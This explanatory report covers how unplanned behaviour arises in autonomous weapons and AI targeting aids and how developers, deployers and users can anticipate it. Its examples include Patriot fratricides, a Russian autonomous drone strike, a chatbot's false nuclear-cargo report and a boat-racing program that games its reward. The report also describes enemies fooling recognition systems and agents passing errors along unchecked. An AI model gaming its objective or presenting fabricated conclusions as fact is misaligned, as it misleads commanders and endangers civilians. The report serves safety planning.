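# Planning for unexpected behaviour in autonomous military systems: what developers, deployers and users each have to anticipate

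## What counts as unexpected behaviour, and who are the developers, deployers and users?

Autonomous military systems are weapons and software that do part of the work of finding, choosing or attacking targets without a person directing each step. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades. Many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI), usually programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Occasionally such a system does something that nobody who built, bought or used it had in mind, and people can die as a result. The company that builds the system, the ministry or armed service that fields it, and the soldiers who use it could look for such behaviour in advance and agree on what to do when it happens anyway. People disagree about how to divide this work among them, partly because they use key terms loosely.

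### Weapons that fire and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, can select and engage (attack) targets with no further action from an operator. This definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive under which the Pentagon develops and uses such weapons. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's gun that detects incoming missiles and fires at them faster than any human could. The Pentagon fielded guns of this type in the 1980s, according to Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly of the Pentagon, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. A sailor can switch the gun on and off, but it still counts as autonomous because nobody picks which missiles it fires at, and a weapon can meet the definition without using AI.

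A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or summarises information, or proposes targets or actions, for a human who decides. For example, a program might compare the daily movements of a city's residents with those of suspected fighters and list the closest matches for an intelligence analyst. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes reported uses roughly like this.

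Both an autonomous weapon and the list-making program can lead to deaths, but Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the weapon's direct risk from the program's indirect risk. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the attack follows unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by the list-making program causes harm only when a person accepts the entry and acts on it. How much protection that extra step gives depends on the person. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, reduces that protection, and there is none if an analyst approves every entry.

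The same equipment can also fall on either side of the line, depending on its mode. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode in which the operator fires and an "auto-fire" mode in which the system engages the selected target by itself. US targeting doctrine is also moving towards more autonomy. A revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Horowitz (2025) had already pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US weapons policy contains no such requirement; the directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

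Other governments define autonomy differently. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a definition so demanding that the ministry could declare it owned no fully autonomous weapons. A 2022 edition softened this, according to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026). In Geneva, a group of government experts agreed on a characterisation close to the American definition, but limited to systems that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, a United Nations transcript shows. In November, states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

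Most of this does not apply to decision-support software. The Pentagon's directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that an earlier Geneva draft would not cover targeting aids either. So the directive's testing and design requirements do not apply to the software behind an analyst's target list, even when that list determines what a weapon will hit.

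### From the model maker to the operator

ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes Ukrainian weapons that keep flying when jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometre. The weapon may carry a library of permitted targets, and it hits one of them. Suppose an army orders a drone of this kind.

A model maker trains the recognition program on pictures of military vehicles, and the choice of pictures limits what the program can tell apart. An integrator installs the program in an airframe with a camera, an autopilot and a warhead, and sets how close a match must be before the drone attacks. Both firms are developers, a term for anyone who designs, trains, integrates or updates the system. The ministry is the deployer. It buys, tests and approves the drone and writes the rules for its use. The operating envelope is the set of conditions of place, time, target, weather,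 data and enemy action for which the ministry has tested and approved the drone. The users are the commander who orders a strike in a particular valley on a particular night and the operator who launches the drone.

The company that makes a model may know little about how it is used in combat. The American company Scale AI has advertised a chatbot, Defense Llama, that helps planners choose a munition for a target. Scale AI built it on a general-purpose model from Meta. If an air force used the chatbot, Meta would be a developer of a targeting aid, even though it would know little about the targets.

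The US directive places its explicit duties on the Department of Defense's own organisations. The armed services must design weapons to minimise failures, test those weapons and certify that operators have had the right training. Combatant commanders, who run US operations, must use the weapons in ways consistent with that design, testing and training. These duties apply to a company only to the extent that a contract or some other law imposes them.

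In practice, these roles change. A drone unit whose recognition program keeps missing a newly painted enemy truck may retrain it overnight on the unit's own footage. The unit is then a developer, even if it is officially a user, and in the morning it flies a program that the ministry never tested. The Pentagon requires its testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. It also wants changes tested, and a unit under fire will struggle to do both. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that states have to assess a new weapon's lawfulness beforehand, and that updates and further training undermine the premise of that assessment.

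A company engineer who sits in the headquarters and adjusts the software between strikes is a developer doing part of the user's job. This overlap of roles will probably become more common in the United States under Project Agincourt, a Pentagon initiative of September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project brings military operators together with entrepreneurs and moves buying decisions closer to front-line units. Combatant commanders would also get more freedom to choose their own mix of systems, making them partly deployers.

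Ministries also write their own software. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 makes development teams fully accountable for their code, including AI-generated code, and requires a human to review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Here the developer and deployer are the same institution, so it is checking its own work unless it keeps its programmers and testers separate.

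The workable rule is to assign roles by what people do. Anyone who changes the model, whatever organisation they belong to, has to answer the developer's questions about that change.

### Failure, unintended engagement and emergent behaviour

The Department of Defense defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include human error, faulty interaction between human and machine, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications, cyber-attacks, jamming, decoys, and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and it includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

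Failures and unintended engagements are different things. A Phalanx that does not fire at an incoming missile has failed without engaging anything. A weapon can also do exactly what its engineers specified and kill someone the commander never meant to attack. That is an unintended engagement, but whether it is also a failure depends on whose intention "as intended" refers to. The drafters use minimising failure to mean reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, not to zero, while still accomplishing the mission.

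The same directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but its glossary doesn't define the phrase. A usable definition is behaviour of the whole system that nobody specified and that nobody can infer by examining its parts separately. Suppose the drone destroys a farmer's lorry. The cause could be a cracked lens, an operator who typed the wrong grid square, or an enemy who fed the drone a false position. An officer might also have sent the drone to destroy the lorry on purpose, in which case the machine worked and the fault is entirely human. None of these cases is emergent behaviour, because an investigator can point to a part, a slip or an act that accounts for the result.

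Suppose the recognition program mistakes a lorry for a tank once in a thousand looks. The ministry accepted that rate for a drone that flies straight at its target and looks only a few times. But to avoid wasting the drone, the integrator programmed the autopilot to circle after losing the link until the program finds a match. If a lorry is in view for a thousand looks, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. (This assumes the errors are independent. Successive images resemble each other, so the true figure would differ, but more looks still mean more chances of error.) The drone can therefore destroy a lorry even though the program and the autopilot both meet their specifications.

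An engineer who knew about both the error rate and the circling would catch this problem in an afternoon, so emergent behaviour can be foreseeable. But the model maker knows the error rate and the integrator knows about the circling, and perhaps neither knows both.

The case is also borderline, because the circling began when the enemy jammed the link. Under the Pentagon's list, an investigator could classify the whole incident as jamming. But the enemy did not choose the lorry, and armies buy such drones to operate under jamming. The directive also requires testing against realistic enemy countermeasures. For planning purposes, it makes more sense to call the behaviour emergent, because that label directs attention to the part of the design that someone can change.

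### Looking ahead and answering afterwards

The duty to anticipate is the responsibility to look for possible unexpected behaviour and prepare for it before any harm occurs. Answerability is the responsibility, after harm occurs, to explain it, take blame or punishment for it, or pay for it. Everyday talk of who is "responsible" for a weapon mixes the two.

Sometimes they do fall on one person. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares the user of a military AI system to the handler of a combat dog. A core part of deciding to take off the muzzle is allowing for the dog's mistakes, so the handler is responsible for what the dog then does. The comparison works best where the handler has trained with the dog and knows its habits. The drone's operator, however, knows neither the error rate nor the circling rule unless a developer or deployer has passed them on. Blanchard and Bruun allow for this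 when they write that harm can result because a user could not foresee every eventuality, or "was not required to". The second possibility leaves open whether anyone else was required to foresee it.

The duty to answer for harm can also arise without a breach of the duty to anticipate it. A state might pay compensation for the lorry, for example, even though every party looked for problems as hard as anyone could ask. A model maker might also breach the duty to anticipate by neglecting to test in snow, but be lucky and have no harm to answer for. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that states have affirmed human responsibility and a responsible chain of command for such systems. This suggests that humans must answer for harm, but it doesn't settle who should have looked for problems beforehand, which is a separate question from who can fairly be blamed.

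### Planning for what nobody predicted

Prevention makes unexpected behaviour rarer. The ministry might cap the number of looks, or forbid the drone in farming country. A contingency plan is for the times when prevention fails, and it is an agreed set of triggers, actions, decision-makers and messages. A trigger is an observation that people have agreed in advance will start the plan, such as a strike outside the assigned area. The system then goes into a safe state, the condition for a system that people can no longer rely on. A drone might return to base or hold fire, and analysts might go back to compiling lists by hand instead of using the list-making program. Someone needs stop authority, the right to take the system out of use, and someone, not necessarily the same person, needs restart authority, the right to put it back. Investigation, the search for causes, comes afterwards and depends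 on records that somebody decided to keep before anything went wrong.

An army can plan for behaviour that nobody predicted by specifying a symptom and a response, without knowing the cause. For example, it can decide today that any strike outside the assigned area grounds every drone of that type, even if no officer has considered that circling might cause such a strike. The Pentagon uses similar reasoning when, before fielding certain autonomous weapons, it asks for proof that engineers can reprogram them fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that turns up later.

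*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an autonomous system may act with no communications link, faster than a commander can intervene and alongside allied forces' systems. A plan that relies on a human noticing the problem is useless in those conditions. The response has to be built into the machine before launch, so someone must have anticipated, at least roughly, what the unexpected behaviour would look like. Decision-support software may give no visible sign that anything is wrong. A wrong name on a list looks just like a right one, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI can fail in ways that users barely perceive, sometimes until after significant harm. Planning for such software therefore has to begin with someone choosing what to measure.

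## How does behaviour that nobody planned arise?

The circling drone destroyed a lorry because an ordinary error rate combined with an ordinary search pattern, and nobody had considered the two together. Unplanned behaviour can also start with unusual weather, a badly chosen rule, a misread screen, an inventive enemy or a recent software update. Most real accidents combine several of these. The cause matters for planning because it largely determines who could have foreseen the problem.

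The damage from unexpected behaviour depends on how quickly someone can intervene. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, splits control into two abilities: predicting what a machine will do where it operates, and correcting it when the prediction turns out wrong. If a gun attacks a wrong target every ten seconds and its crew needs two minutes to understand and stop it, it will make twelve attacks, or fewer if it runs out of ammunition. If the gun needs approval before every shot, the crew can stop it after one.

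### Conditions unlike the training data

A recognition program learns from pictures that people have labelled. During training, a computer adjusts millions of internal numbers until the program's labels match theirs. This makes the program fairly dependable on similar pictures, but it puts almost no constraint on what the program does with very different ones.

The program also usually has no way to report that an object fits none of its categories. In a typical design it computes a raw score *z* for each category, then divides e<sup>z</sup> for that category by the sum of e<sup>z</sup> over all categories. The results add up to 100% whatever the camera is pointing at. Suppose a drone's program has categories only for tanks, lorries and empty ground, and the drone flies over a combine harvester. If the raw scores are 5 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for ground, the program reports a tank with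 94% confidence. If the integrator set the attack threshold at 90%, the drone attacks the harvester.

Bad weather alone can make a system much less accurate. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, on the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but its accuracy fell to under 30% in bad weather. A developer with enough images of bad weather can measure such a drop, although no test set covers everything. The deployer can then exclude bad weather from the system's operating envelope. An operator who knows only the average figure has no reason to rely on the system less when it snows.

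A drone strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may be an example of behaviour that nobody planned. A small Russian drone hit a wall beside a petrol station and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and investigators told the New York Times that no human was steering it, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out their evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. Investigators also recovered an unencrypted computer holding terrain images and code indicating what kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

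Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone can also fly a fixed route without a link. The code is better evidence, but the New York Times showed the wreckage of only two other drones, not of the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

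In the Ukrainian account, people chose the petrol station and the software chose an object there, probably the propane tanks. The drone never reached them because it could not get round a building, according to The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона*. A Ukrainian drone expert said its makers had trained it in virtual reality, so the simulated approaches may have been less obstructed than the real one. This is a guess, but whoever trained the drone could check it in the training records.

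According to Ukraine, the Russian command had been testing such drones over the city since May, so it had weeks to see how they behaved among buildings. The launch crew knew they were sending explosives to a place where civilians buy fuel. Nobody could recall the drone after launch, because it had no antenna. Nobody may have planned for it to hit that wall, but civilian deaths were foreseeable. Talk of unexpected behaviour should not obscure the decision to attack a petrol station.

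Nvidia, which made the computer, had the least information for anticipating how the weapon would behave. It confirmed that the module in the photographs was its own, a civilian product costing a few hundred dollars, and said it doesn't sell the module in Russia and cannot track resales. Nvidia neither trained nor integrated the weapon, so it was a parts supplier rather than a developer.

### A rule that passes its tests

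Engineers cannot put an intention into a machine, so they give it a measurable goal in its place, such as a score to maximise or a threshold to cross. They usually test the machine against that same goal. If the tests leave out a situation in which meeting the goal does not fulfil the intention, the machine can meet the goal there and still behave in a way that nobody wanted.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a harmless case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to score as many points as possible in a boat-racing game. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same few targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

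Rules written by hand, without machine learning, can go wrong in the same way. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the classification rule was too broad. It was based on the many anti-radiation missiles in the world's arsenals, and a descending jet could match it. A rule based only on the missiles Iraq had could have been much narrower.

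Several protections failed at once. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded queries from friendly radars, but the Tornado's had probably lost power without its crew noticing. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the soldiers had little contact with other units that might have known whose aircraft this was. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the soldiers had waited.

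The manufacturer knew the rule. The US Army knew, or could easily have found out, which missiles Iraq had, and it was able to ask for a narrower rule or tell crews about the weakness. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent decades working on the Patriot, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had already shown that it classified tracks unreliably. The soldiers in the battery knew the least but were responsible for the last check.

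A rule like this can perform very well in tests and still be dangerous in a particular war. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted in its report on the Patriot's performance (2005) that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. Patriot radars may therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If one observation in a million leads to a wrongful shot, five million observations lead to five wrongful shots on average, but a few hundred test flights would almost certainly produce none.

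### Small faults in tightly coupled parts

Ten days after the Tornado, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. Scharre reconstructs the sequence in a later book, *Army of None* (2018). A battery detected a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The launchers were on standby, so the system could not fire by itself. Headquarters ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", intending the crew to prepare. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

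None of these steps was lethal by itself. The automatic mode was useful against a real missile, which leaves a crew very little time. The false track would have done nothing while the launchers were on standby, but the routine order "Ready" removed that fallback. The order was sensible if a person still had to fire. The crew could see the mode on their console, while the officer who gave the order was thinking about the threat.

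Two US Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025 went wrong in a similar way, though nobody died (Reuters, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China*, 2025). In one test, an unmanned boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second unmanned boat hit its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies. In the other test, some weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, and rescuers pulled him out.

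A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error as well as software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Such failures are likely where two companies' products connect, because each company can test its own half thoroughly and still not know what the other half does when a message arrives late. Only the Navy had access to all the pieces, and it was running these tests partly to find out how they worked together. The tests did help to show that, but the captain was lucky. Someone could have asked beforehand what would happen if the towed boat started its engines, and either immobilised it or kept people off the tow. Afterwards the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris,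 a supplier of autonomy software.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce accidents like these however careful people are. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which made things worse. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

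Perrow's argument relies on two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators can't see or don't expect. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next with no slack, so nobody has time to work out what is happening. Complexity produces the surprising combination of faults, and tight coupling lets it spread. Perrow added that the remedies conflict, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, whereas tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures that everyone follows at once. He thought no organisation could do both well. Extra safety devices only help so much, because each one adds parts and connections. The Hornet's pilot, for example, died because a safety setting interacted with an order.

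Two works from 2016 applied the theory to autonomous weapons. Scharre concluded that better design, testing and training can make accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them, and that failures in complex systems are inevitable over a long enough time. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reached much the same conclusion. It added that the usual debate about who is responsible for an attack misses part of the problem, because system accidents happen even where accountability procedures are strong.

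Scharre and UNIDIR disagree about how much people can help. Scharre recommends teaming humans with machines wherever possible, since a human who approves each engagement is a natural fail-safe. UNIDIR thinks such teams are not enough on their own. It cites aerospace research in which more automation sometimes increased operators' workload and left them struggling to understand what the machine was doing. The Patriot cases fit UNIDIR's worry, since soldiers were present both times. But Scharre's point still holds in cases where the person has both time and some independent information. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had very little of either.

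Research on high-reliability organisations gives more reason for hope. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets within metres of fuel and weapons. Accidents are surprisingly rare. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of shifting authority to whoever is best placed to judge. Even the most junior sailor on deck must stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. The crews seem to combine discipline with local freedom, which Perrow thought impossible.

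The US Navy's submarine safety programme supports the hopeful view too. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. The last, the *Thresher*, sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy then began certifying every part that keeps water out, and it hasn't lost a certified submarine since.

Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), expecting the optimistic one to do better. Instead, he found a series of near misses that supported Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The alarm went out to other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, which sent pilots to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

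Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it has no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and a believer can always answer a good safety record by saying the accident hasn't happened yet. The carrier and submarine results are real, but they come from organisations that repeat the same operations for years on equipment they know well. An army that changes its drone software every few weeks, against an enemy who is trying to fool it, can't build up experience in the same way. A sailor can also stop a flight deck only because there are seconds or minutes to spare. The research therefore gives deployers good reason to copy carrier habits where they can, such as letting anyone stop operations, but it doesn't give them much reason to expect carrier-like safety from weapons that act faster than people. An armed force that fields such weapons still needs a plan for accidents.

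### People misreading the machine

Some unplanned behaviour arises when a person misinterprets a machine's output and other people act on that misinterpretation. In experiments, many people trust machines too readily, but misinterpretation can also come from the way an organisation passes information along.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), who broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, quote one source as saying that the report "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the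 operation.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays CNN's account of what happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, classified intercepts and public information. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report and sent it out.

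That second use of AI was probably responsible for much of the harm, because it hid the fact that a doubtful answer had come from a chatbot. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that, once in the standard format, the answer looked like any other report. Commanders treated it as accurate, and they could reasonably assume that an analyst had weighed the evidence.

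Chatbot developers know that their products can produce fluent falsehoods. CNN could not establish whether this chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, so outsiders do not know who developed it or what warnings came with it. The military, as deployer, had rushed AI tools out to its staff, and officials told CNN that there was no single set of standards for checking the tools' output. The analyst had the manifest and could have checked the chatbot's conclusion against it. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that it is unclear whether the analyst knew of the error, or what checks anyone made before the report circulated. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*.

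The fallback was a late second check by officials, which worked, but the reporting describes no rule that required it. A label on the report showing that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have prompted the same question before the aircraft took off.

People can be slow to correct a mistake even when the right information is on the screen. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after its crew mistook friendly aircraft for anti-ship missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order the crew to stop firing for almost five minutes. People fired the weapons in this case, but the delay is a warning for anyone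 whose plan assumes that a supervisor will stop an autonomous weapon within seconds.

### Machines reacting to machines

Unplanned behaviour can also arise between systems that each work correctly. Suppose one country's border patrol drone treats a radar lock as a threat and responds by jamming. The neighbouring country's air-defence system locks its radar onto unknown drones, treats jamming as the start of an attack and responds by firing. When the two first meet, the radar locks on, the drone jams it and the air-defence system fires, all within seconds. Both systems followed their rules, but nobody on either side specified this sequence or could have predicted it by examining only one of them. UNIDIR's list of possible causes of failure includes this kind of interaction under the name "flash war".

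The term "flash war" recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales and American share prices dropped by about 9%, then largely recovered within the hour. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped to end the fall by pausing trade in one key contract for five seconds. The exchange could do this because every trader used its system, but two hostile armies share no system that could pause both sides.

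Unplanned behaviour can also arise between friendly machines. A group of *n* drones contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 drones form 1,225 pairs, each of which could interact in an unforeseen way. If every drone can be in one of three modes, such as searching, attacking or returning, the group has 3<sup>50</sup> possible combinations, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is too many for any programme to test. Designers can reduce the problem by limiting which drones may react to which, and most combinations are surely harmless, but testers still have to guess which ones to test.

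Copies of the same software can all fail together. If each of 50 drones has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing on a given night, an average of half a drone will do so per night, whether the failures are independent or share a cause. If they're independent, the chance that ten or more drones go wrong on the same night is about 7 in 100 billion, but if a single shared flaw causes them all, there is a 1% chance that all 50 go wrong at once. Scharre warns of this possibility and calls the worst case mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. Test reports tend to give an average failure rate, and a buyer can't tell from that whether the failures are independent or share a cause.

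Decision-support software can also divide its work among several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. One might gather intelligence, another assess it and a third draft the report. If each agent builds on what it receives without checking it, an early mistake could pass through all three and appear well supported in the report. The three agents would then not provide the three checks a deployer might expect. A developer can test for this by planting errors in the first agent's output and counting how many reach the report.

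### Enemies who adapt

Enemies, unlike the weather, deliberately try to defeat a weapon's recognition program. They watch what the weapon attacks, try changes and keep the ones that work. The developers tested the weapon against the tricks they knew about, so its accuracy falls as the enemy learns, even if the software doesn't change.

Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes an American military research project in which engineers spent six days training a camera system to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system had learned from people who were walking. The engineers would not have thought of the box, but motivated Marines came up with it in an afternoon. This is a reason to have outsiders attack a system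 before it is fielded, and to expect that real enemies will still find something new.

An enemy can exploit a machine without breaking into its software, by learning how it responds and then arranging things so that its normal response does harm. UNIDIR calls this "behavioural hacking" and lists it alongside ordinary hacking as a cause of failure. An army that knows a drone attacks propane tanks can hide its tanks, or put a decoy next to something the drone's owners would not want to hit.

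Ukraine obtained this sort of knowledge in Zaporizhzhia, where some of the drones failed to explode. The computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read which kinds of object the software had learned to attack. Russian developers could have foreseen that a few drones would land intact. The crews who launch the next wave may now know less about how the software behaves than the people under attack. A deployer whose system has been captured should review its operating envelope, because the old test results only show how the weapon performs against an enemy who doesn't know how it works.

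### Updates and learning after fielding

An update meant to fix unexpected behaviour can introduce more of it. Changing one part of a system can disrupt another that depended on its old behaviour. In programs that learn from examples, retraining on new pictures can also worsen performance on old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If a drone unit retrains its program overnight to find a newly painted truck, the program may become worse at telling ambulances from troop carriers.

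The clearest example is an earlier Patriot failure. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was on duty but did not fire. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Because 0.1 has no exact binary form, the computer used a 24-bit approximation that was slightly too small, and the clock lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the clock was off by about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

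The Patriot radar compares one time with another, so a consistent clock error would mostly have cancelled out. Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that programmers had improved the time calculation in only some parts of the code. As a result, the radar was comparing a more accurate time with a less accurate one.

The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that Israeli users had noticed the system lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running, and that they reported this two weeks before the Scud attack on Dhahran. The Army had assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. Within days it corrected the software and warned users that "very long run times" could cause problems, but it didn't say how long that was. The crew in Dhahran could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took about a minute,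 but they didn't know they needed to. The corrected software reached them the day after the attack.

Every party in this case had looked for problems to some degree, and one of them had found the right one, but a number was missing from a message. Systems that keep learning in the field make such messages harder to write, because their behaviour changes without a release that someone could announce. A targeting aid that learns from its own results can also reinforce its own mistakes. If it wrongly flags a district, analysts send more sensors there, the sensors find more suspicious movement, and the aid raises the district's score.

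### When the role of AI is undisclosed

Investigators could connect each Patriot accident to a mechanism because they had the records and published at least some findings. Without such records and findings, outsiders can conclude little about the American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Iranian state media give a higher death toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

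Part of the explanation is an outdated database. The building stood on land that had belonged to an Iranian naval unit, and the US target database still listed it as military. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to that database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. A list compiled from the same database without AI could have contained the same error.

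The reports about the software are harder to reconcile. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. However, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which people ignored to save time.

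These accounts suggest different causes. If staff expected a check that the software didn't perform, they misunderstood the software, and someone should have told them what it could do. If the warnings appeared and people overrode them, the software worked and the fault lies with whoever set the pace. Both could be true of different programs or different people. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, but a company might do that after either kind of failure. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also stresses that the public evidence doesn't establish that an AI system selected the school.

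A record of what the reviewers saw on their screens would settle much of this. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigation began in March and had been nearly complete for months (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). In October the defence secretary's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon said in October that the investigation was still going on.

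## What can the developer find out, and what must it pass on?

A developer can run its system thousands of times before anyone's life depends on the result. It also has the source code, the training data and the engineers who made the design choices, so it is better placed than the ministry or a drone crew to find unplanned behaviour early. But testing has limits, some of which are easy to calculate.

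### Working backwards from the harm

Hazard analysis means listing the harms a system could cause and working backwards to the events that could lead to them. With older methods, analysts mostly look for parts that might break, so they would probably miss the problem with the circling drone, whose parts all worked. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, they identify which commands within a system could be dangerous, and when. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes STPA as promising for AI because it can reveal losses that occur while every component works properly.

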